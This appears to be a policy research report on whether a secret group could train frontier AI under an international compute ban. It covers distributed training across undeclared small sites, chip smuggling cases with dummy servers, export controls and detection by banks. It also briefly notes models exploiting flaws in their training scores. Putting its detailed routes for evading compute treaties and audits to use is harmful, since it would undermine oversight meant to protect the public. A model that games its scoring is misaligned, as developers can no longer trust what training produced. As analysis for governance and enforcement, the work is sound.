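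Reinforcement learning is easy to demonstrate but hard to do well. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced its basic effect in a small model for about $30, but on simple number puzzles. Training a general-purpose model requires thousands of varied tasks with reliable scoring, and developers have to notice when the model exploits a flaw in that scoring.

DeepSeek's staff show how a team can acquire these skills. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in a study for the Hoover Institution, examined more than 200 researchers credited on the company's first five major papers. Over half had studied and worked only in China, so they had not learned their skills at the leading American companies. But the team had practice, because DeepSeek had trained several models before V3, High-Flyer had already built a cluster of 10,000 chips, and 31 of the researchers had worked on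 all five papers. A secret team of capable engineers could probably learn in the same way, though it would need more time and have more failed runs.

### How much computing power new ideas need

A group that wanted to go beyond published methods would have to run its own experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, tried to measure how large such experiments have been. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he added up the computation for all the models trained in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

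Many of the experiments used very little computation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine innovations needed negligible computation, in most cases because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett estimates that a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list.

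His appendix gives hardware figures for 23 of the 36 innovations. Fifteen of these needed no more than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would not have to be declared under the MIRI draft. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable.

The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence about recent research than about older work. The list has eight innovations from 2024, and Barnett found no hardware figure for any of them. Seven of the eight took more than 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. Excluding the negligible cases, the computation used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year across the list. If that growth continued, the typical experiment would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

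Even so, the largest item on the list took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A group able to carry out one forbidden 10^24 FLOP run would have had enough compute for any one of these experiments.

A small team would not have known in advance which experiments to run. Barnett counted only successful, published work, and he notes that failed attempts and later tests at larger scale may have used much more compute. If a team had to try ten ideas at 10^23 FLOP each to find one that worked, it would use 10^24 FLOP per success. Scher reports that people in the industry often see ideas do well in small tests and then fail in large ones, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some methods help only at scale. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, and a shortage might push them towards ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett's study also leaves out post-training, where much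 recent progress has occurred.

### Can AI agents replace the staff?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could reduce the number of people a secret project has to recruit. Scher reports that the leading companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, although humans remain important. He expects AI systems to take on much more of this work within several years, and by the time an international agreement takes effect they may do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it.

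OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI agents at a leading company work alongside some of the best researchers in the field and have far more chips than a secret project would. A small team could not count on its agents helping as much. They would also need chips for their experiments, and Scher notes that studies disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research.

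Agents would probably help most with repeating a known training recipe, because most of that work is engineering and the team can check it against published results. A team looking for new methods also has to decide which ideas to try and whether a promising small test would hold up at scale. Mistakes in these decisions are harder to notice, so the team would still need experienced people to supervise the agents.

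A clandestine developer would also have to choose which AI agents to use. The best ones run on their providers' computers, where the providers could notice a forbidden project. An open-weight model can run in private, but it would use some of the hidden chips needed for the training run. Scher warns that AIs that do research would be harder to detect than human researchers, since they are easy to copy and the smaller models run on consumer hardware. He therefore suggests that an agreement also try to prevent the development and spread of models that can do AI research.

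### Catching up and moving ahead

A small team with enough chips could probably catch up with an older frontier model. Arcee's 30 people did similar work openly in six months. A secret team would have no outside suppliers and could not easily hire more people when it ran into problems, so it might need a year or two and a few failed runs. A team that only wanted to train an open-weight model further might manage with a dozen good engineers and some AI agents. The danger of the resulting model would depend largely on what developers had already released when the ban began. If the best open model were only slightly below the danger level, a very small group might be able to close the gap.

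Moving ahead of the public state of the art would be much harder. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. If 10,000 people had been doing such work, the remaining effort would equal that of 100 to 1,000 full-time researchers, spread across projects that could not publish or compare results. He expects that researchers with few resources would make progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if they made any at all.

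The hardest possibility to rule out is that a small team finds a new approach, because the first experiments might be as small as those behind the transformer. But it took many companies years of larger runs to learn how much the transformer could do. A secret team would have to do that work alone, unless open-weight agents became good enough at choosing and judging experiments to help.

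## Could the training be spread over many small sites?

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared, so a clandestine developer might divide its hardware among many sites of that size and connect them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but inspectors could enforce the rule only if they discovered that the sites were connected.

### How distributed training works

In an ordinary data centre, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every training step, the groups average the parameter changes they have calculated, so the copies stay identical. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Jaime Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculates that a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take 5,000 years to train over connections that upload 60 megabits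 a second, because each exchange would last eight days.

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a fixed number of steps, say 100. It then calculates how far each parameter has moved and sends those differences to the other sites. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the old copy and start again. In one early run, INTELLECT-1, the sites trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates.

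Developers also compress the updates by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later exchange. Covenant-72B, a 2026 training run, made its updates about 146 times smaller this way. Newer versions of DiLoCo send one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training.

The main loss is in the model's quality, because the copies at different sites diverge between exchanges, and an average of several good models can be worse than any one of them. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

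Every site has to hold the whole model, plus the working data that training requires, so the memory at each site limits the model's size. Adding sites makes training faster but does not make room for more parameters. A large network of sites therefore trains a small model on far more data than is efficient, when the same computation would have produced a better result with a larger model.

Some developers avoid this limit by splitting the model across sites. Each site holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Small machines can then train a large model together, but they have to exchange data constantly, and compressing that data can reduce the model's quality.

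### The largest public runs

Where the developers gave no total for computation, the table estimates it from parameters and tokens, as before.

| Run | Parameters | Computation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | up to 14 sites at once |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20 sites with 8 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer hardware |
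| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 single chips in 5 data centres |

None of these runs reached the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest of them. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls it a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Each of its sites had eight Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, so the MIRI draft would have required every participant to declare its hardware.

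The two runs that split the model are more relevant to very small sites. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that divided Pluralis-8B into seven stages and trained it for 40 days while contributors joined and left hundreds of times. The network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and the model was almost as good as one trained in a single place. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports about 65% of normal speed for a much larger model, but that run lasted only two days. At 9,000 tokens a second, the same 48 chips would have needed seven years to train the model on the customary 20 tokens per parameter. The run shows that the connections work, but it doesn't show that the finished model would be good, and Cruz's company sells the technology. The company 0G cites a run with 107 billion parameters, but its engineers only simulated the slow connections.

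Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and a site can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. A group could use the same method to train an open-weight model beyond the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

Sevilla expects that much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible, but he doubts that their organisers can find enough chips. The compute used in the largest such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. To gauge how far this growth could go, he looks at two other networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, could have done 2 ×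 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. The Bitcoin network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for enough AI chips to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. He concludes that training projects run over the internet are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

His comparison applies to networks that recruit the public. A clandestine developer could hardly do that, because inspectors could join too. The developer would have to supply its own chips, so its budget would matter more than the number of volunteers.

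### MIRI's simulation

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to test how well someone could evade the draft treaty this way. The simulated developer has at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site, connections of 100 megabits a second between sites and 740 days to train. Rahman chose that period because a ban would slow progress and make long runs worthwhile. At the current pace of progress, a project that started later with better chips and methods would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months.

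The simulator multiplies the number of operations the chips perform by η, which accounts for losses from distribution, such as drift between the copies, and by χ, which accounts for the loss from training a model that is too small. For example, 34 sites could perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations. With η at 0.37, these are equivalent to 10^25 operations in a single data centre. Memory restricts the model to 160 billion parameters, which gives a χ of 0.63, so the model would be as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 6.4 × 10^24 operations.

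The table shows the cheapest network that Rahman found for each target. The GH200 is related to the H100 but has more memory. The last column includes both losses.

| Target | Sites | Total chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 112 GH200s | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
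| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Spreading a training run over many sites is affordable up to 10^25 FLOP, at about three times the cost of a single cluster. Beyond that it becomes extremely wasteful. The distributed 10^26 FLOP run needs 75,000 H100s, while one data centre could complete it with about 2,000 on the same assumptions. Rahman's results don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. Even the largest network produces a model equivalent to a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly what GPT-4 took. Better training methods would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but the leading companies have those methods too.

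The simulation is also more reliable for the smaller networks. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, and the largest networks in his table have hundreds of times as many sites. He also assumes that the developer never runs out of good text, although a run of 10^26 FLOP would need more text than anyone has yet collected from the open web.

### The memory limit

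The simulation showed a gap in the draft treaty, which measured clusters only by speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so nobody would have to declare them, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory compared with 1,280, so each site could train a much larger model. MIRI has since changed the definition to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips.

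According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published in April before the full paper, the new rule nearly doubles an evader's cost and forces them to use five times as many sites. The full paper gives a smaller cost increase, about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The rule would affect few legitimate owners, because research workstations and standard eight-chip servers are well below the limit.

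However, the limit makes no difference to some of the networks in the table. The cheapest ones for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use sites of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. Even at 10^25 FLOP, a developer could avoid most of the extra cost by paying for faster internet. With connections of one gigabit a second, the cheapest network in Rahman's simulation has 16 sites of 16 H100s and costs $13 million. It produces a model nearly as good as the one from 34 sites with slower connections. Rahman points out that fast internet costs very little compared with the chips at each site.

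Splitting the model between sites could weaken the limit further. Rahman included this method, but in his results it helps only with very large networks. Avraham and colleagues' run, published two months later, worked better than expected under his more cautious assumptions. But their model had fewer than 9 billion parameters, and nobody has completed a run like this with a large one.

### Could so many sites stay secret?

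To break the 10^24 limit, a developer would need only two sites, and the people training the model could look after both themselves. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet. That is probably true of a network that large, but Rahman's paper mentions only hundreds or thousands of sites, and the biggest network in his table has 4,706.

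The number of technicians needed depends partly on how often chips fail. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, the network with 75,000 chips would have about 36 failures a day, spread over thousands of addresses. The network with 34 sites would have one failure every four days, and its engineers could fix many of these failures remotely. Half a dozen technicians could probably manage that network, and a few dozen people could run five times as many sites.

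Many of these people would not need to know what they were working on. A room with 16 H100s would be legal under the draft, and a technician could easily believe that a small business was using it to run existing models. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much. Rahman estimates that each site could use less than 40 megabits a second, less than an average American household connection can carry, and the traffic would be encrypted. He thinks chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers would work better, and he rates both as highly effective against private groups. He rates the memory limit as only moderately effective.

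A search of one site might still expose the others, for instance through its software or records. Inspectors would then have to act quickly, because with newer methods training can continue after some sites are shut down.

A company with many branches, such as a telecoms operator or a small cloud provider, would find a distributed project easiest to staff. It already has suitable premises, technicians who travel between them and an ordinary reason to buy servers. A wealthy individual could easily pay for 34 sites, but 625 would require an organisation as large as a mid-sized company, with many more people who might talk. The hypothetical criminal group with $50 million a year to spare could buy the hardware for 34 sites and might be good at running hidden premises, but it would struggle to find engineers who could keep the training working. Probably no private group could operate 4,706 sites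 secretly.

### What happens as training needs less computation

The argument that there would be too many sites to hide becomes much weaker as methods improve. No network in the simulation can currently train a model as capable as Grok 4, which would take the equivalent of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in one place. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, the network with 4,706 sites could train such a model after 1.8 years, and the network with 34 sites would need only eight months more. If a ban slowed the fall to twofold a year, the two networks would need 4.6 and 6.3 years. These estimates assume that better methods help small, scattered clusters as much as large data centres, which they may not.

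A tenfold improvement in training methods would let fewer than seven sites match the model that 4,706 can train today. The number of sites falls so quickly because a smaller run also wastes less. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. By Rahman's figures, general progress in training methods would contribute more to that than progress in distribution.

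Governments could respond by lowering the 16-chip limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive, since inspectors would have to monitor many more owners. In his plan, the restrictions on research would also cover distributed training.

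## Could a private group get the chips without being noticed?

The 34-site network in Rahman's simulation needs 544 advanced chips, and a training run on the scale of Grok 4 needs tens of thousands. The closest evidence on whether a private group could secretly buy that many comes from cases of chip smuggling to China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. US prosecutors have since charged several private networks with diversion, which means sending controlled chips to a user or country other than the one declared.

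### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men over sales of servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers with customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and the group gave Supermicro false records to get the orders approved. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm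 then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not said how much reached China in total.

Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. By then the real servers were gone, and the group had allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, the US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. The day before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. Prosecutors allege that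 Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but EconoTimes now gives his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large, and neither he nor Liaw has been tried.

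Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first made them suspicious. They say the scheme began around October 2023, so it ran for more than two years before anyone was charged.

### Smaller networks

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, exposed a buyer who seems to have obtained chips without help from inside a manufacturer. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and described them on shipping papers as adapter cards and similar parts. A prosecutor said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty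 to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) that Hao Global had virtually no assets of its own. More than $50 million of the funding came from China by wire transfer, which a bank could have noticed.

The same investigation led to charges against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who each ran an American technology company. Workers at Gong's warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for Sandkyan, a company that did not exist. Officials detained at least one shipment, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story to tell them to get it released. The Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, when they were still unproven.

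The Janford Realtor case, in Tampa, was smaller. Janford was supposedly a property company, but prosecutors say it never completed a deal. Their indictment, announced in November 2025, accused four people of using the company to send 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. American authorities arrested a technology executive in California on suspicion of smuggling $300 million worth of Nvidia servers, according to Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases by December 2026. Some defendants had pleaded guilty, and in one case a court had excluded key evidence.

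The table shows estimates of the largest training run that the hardware in each case could complete in a year at 40% of its peak speed. Where prosecutors gave only a dollar value, the estimate assumes a price of $50,000 per H100, as in Rahman's simulation. The Taiwan estimate assumes eight chips per server.

| Case | Hardware | H100-equivalents | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, all purchases | $2.5 billion | 50,000 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
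| Supermicro, a few weeks in 2025 | $510 million | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hsu) | $160 million | 3,200 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Keelung | 74 servers | 1,300 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | 130 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

Even the smallest of these purchases would be enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If one project had received all the Supermicro purchases, it could have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4. The Gatekeeper figure is an upper estimate because it includes chips that agents seized before export.

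How much a network can buy seems to depend on who belongs to it. Hsu got thousands of chips with a shell company, a willing supplier and other people's money. A billionaire could do the same with their own money, and a criminal group could do it on a smaller scale. Buying tens of thousands allegedly took a co-founder and a manager who could push the orders through. Most private groups would struggle to recruit people like that, but a cloud company or server maker already employs them.

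### How far the comparison carries over

The smugglers only had to get the chips to China, a large country where buyers wanted them and American inspectors could not search freely. The buyers could then install them in ordinary data centres. Under an international ban, a clandestine developer would also have to keep its chips hidden for as long as the training lasted, unless it found a country willing to tolerate the project.

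The rules that the smugglers evaded were also fairly weak. In another of the five American cases, in Los Angeles, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. Inspectors checking exports to China had no general register of chips to consult. The MIRI draft would create one, which inspectors could use to notice when a chip disappeared on its way to a declared facility.

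In other ways a clandestine developer would have an easier task than a smuggling business. Smugglers make money from repeated shipments, and each one risks detection, but a secret project might need only one delivery. It could also finish training before an investigation was complete. About ten months passed between the deliveries of spring 2025 and the Supermicro indictment, and 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

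The known cases are the ones that failed, so nobody can tell from them what share of smuggled chips the authorities catch. Senator Mike Rounds's office has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rounds was promoting his own smuggling bill, but court cases alone show that private networks can obtain thousands of chips under today's rules. Those cases are much weaker evidence of what such networks could do under a ban.

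### What suppliers have to check

American officials responded to the smuggling routes with a new rule. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have required a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments.

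Sales records alone don't reliably show where chips end up. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister said most of the chips recorded as sales to the country never physically enter it. This can be legal, since a company may pay from one country and take delivery in another, but it means investigators have to track shipments as well as invoices.

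Supplier checks need to test the hardware too, because dummy servers like these can pass an audit that only counts boxes and reads serial numbers. To confirm that the chips are present, an auditor has to switch on a random sample of machines and have them do a calculation that a dummy could not.

Insiders may be more useful than audits for detecting chip smuggling. Rounds's bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines resulting from their information. The Senate has passed it, but the House had not yet voted when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* was published. A scheme that needs executives, brokers, packers and warehouse staff gives many people a chance to claim the reward.

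### Renting the chips instead

A developer that rents computing power never has to receive or hide a chip. Until recently, American export rules hardly covered such rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited.

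BIS tightened its controls on remote access to chips in stages. In May 2025, it warned that suppliers might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made customer screening a condition of certain licences to export chips to China, to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

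The November rule goes much further, requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or about twenty other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for arithmetic precision. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

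Several details of the rule would help enforce a frontier ban. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. The rule also covers computing that reaches the customer through an intermediary. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the supplier must resolve the question before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the authorities will presume a supplier in this position knew of the forbidden use.

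But the rule depends on where the customer is based, not on what it trains, so a European or American company could rent any number of chips without triggering it. The threshold is also too high for a strict ban, because 750 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, nine times the MIRI draft's limit.

A cloud provider could enforce a ban more directly, because it knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It could report large jobs without reading anyone's data. But a group could divide its work among several accounts, and the provider would have to recognise that they belonged to the same customer. Anthropic faced this problem with resellers of Claude, whose accounts it had to connect before it could see what they were doing together. A training run is harder to split than a list of questions, because its parts have to exchange data regularly. A provider that looked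 for this traffic would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

Customer checks would also fail if the cloud provider doing them had set itself up to serve a clandestine developer. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, including the cloud company Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. American officials inspected Megaspeed's site that June. The company says its business is lawful, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

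### Chips already in circulation

Second-hand chips are harder to trace than new ones. The manufacturer knows the first buyer, but that buyer may resell to a dealer, who may break up a server and sell its chips separately. Old chips would still be useful to a clandestine developer, since 400 A100s could perform more than 10^24 FLOP within a year.

Nvidia argues that diverted servers have short working lives because they receive no official support or software updates (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). The lack of support would inconvenience a business with customers, but it would probably matter less to a secret project, which could keep the same software throughout and set aside spare machines for parts.

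### Making chips report where they are

Location verification could help with both smuggled and resold chips. In the version researchers discuss most, a server at a known address sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply that only it could produce. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

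Location verification works well for export controls, where the aim is to show that a chip in Malaysia has not moved to China. It would be less useful for enforcing a global ban, because a range of 1,000 kilometres does not identify a building, and inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location what it is computing. An owner could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would infer from its silence that something was wrong, and they would know who had bought it, but they would still have to find it.

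The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to mandate a location-tracking mechanism for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called tracking potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. But on 30 November it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track a processor's location.

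The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

The bill may achieve less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee approved in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site, and gives it a year to impose them. Rehman argues that audits should be unannounced, because owners could otherwise prepare for them. She describes herself as a non-expert, but the alleged events in the Supermicro warehouse just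 before the Commerce Department's inspection support her point.

The bill also covers only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips sold between American companies would need no tracking mechanism, and neither would the millions already installed in the United States. A clandestine developer in the United States could therefore buy chips domestically, in the one large market the bill doesn't cover.

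### How many chips could escape

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts to an owner. Many of the other 4.5 million, or 22%, probably belong to ordinary companies that don't publish their purchases but would declare them if the law required it. A government could also demand sales records that Epoch AI cannot see.

One MIRI author has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an international agreement. The range is wide because nobody has tried to register the world's chips, and the number missed would depend on how honestly owners and governments cooperated.

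What a private group could train depends on how many of those chips it could bring together. A single project with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, and one with 500,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in a month. But if small owners held the 10,000 chips in clusters of 16, the chips would be spread over 625 places. A group that tried to buy them would have to approach hundreds of strangers, any of whom might be an informer or might report the group for a reward.

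The easiest chips to hide would be those a company already owned when the ban began. It could leave some of them off the register, with no need for smugglers, false customers or repacked crates. Investigators would then have to compare the register with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, and ask the company to show them every machine it had bought.

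## Can banks and financial intelligence units detect the purchases?

A buyer who deceives a chip supplier still has to pay it. Matthew Axelrod, the US Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, said in 2024 that "every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction," according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions*. Banks already search their customers' payments for signs of money laundering, and since 2022 the United States has asked them to look for export-control violations too. A government enforcing a frontier ban could use the same system to look for clandestine developers.

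### How a payment comes to an investigator's attention

Suppose a front company wants to buy two servers with a total of 16 H100s, which would cost about $800,000 at the price Rahman assumed. It first needs a bank account. The bank checks that the company exists, asks what it does and tries to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank uses this information to judge what kind of payments to expect.

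Software then monitors the account, comparing each payment with the customer's history and stated business and checking names against sanctions lists. An $800,000 transfer to a server dealer would probably trigger an alert if the company had told its bank that it was a property agency, but would look normal if it had said that it ran a data centre. After an alert, an employee reads the account records and any invoices the bank holds, and may ask the customer for an explanation.

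If suspicion remains, the bank has to file a suspicious activity report with the state. American banks must do so when they have reason to suspect that money comes from crime, that a transaction is meant to evade the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose, or that someone is using the bank to commit a crime. The joint notice *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) lists these grounds. The bank may not tell the customer about the report and must keep the supporting documents for five years.

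The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, the national agency that analyses them. In the United States this is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A bank sees only its own customers, but FinCEN can combine reports from many banks and find, for example, that four small companies buying servers share an address. It does much of this work in bulk. Holland & Knight (2026) describes an operation against money laundering near the Mexican border for which FinCEN analysed more than a million reports of cash transactions and about 87,000 suspicious activity reports.

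FinCEN passes promising leads to investigators, who can demand records, question employees and apply for search warrants. A suspicious activity report seldom proves a crime, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

### From dirty money to forbidden goods

A bank looking for money laundering checks where the money came from. Someone buying chips illegally may be using money from legal sources, so to detect the purchase the bank has to find out what the money is paying for.

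FinCEN and the Commerce Department's BIS first asked banks to report suspected export-control evasion in June 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They issued a second alert about Russia in May 2023 and extended the request to the rest of the world that November. Banks now include the key term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT in these reports so that analysts can find them quickly. In the November notice, FinCEN and BIS told banks to look closely at payments for AI chips and other advanced technology. The warning signs they listed include a buyer with almost no web presence, goods that don't fit the buyer's business, a refusal to name the final user and a price far above the market rate. They cautioned that no single sign proves evasion.

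Banks gained a stronger reason to pay attention in October 2024. In *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), BIS warned that a bank breaks the law if it finances a shipment it knows violates export controls. A bank that deliberately ignores the evidence counts as knowing. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce’s BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, this appears to be the first time BIS formally indicated that it could act against banks.

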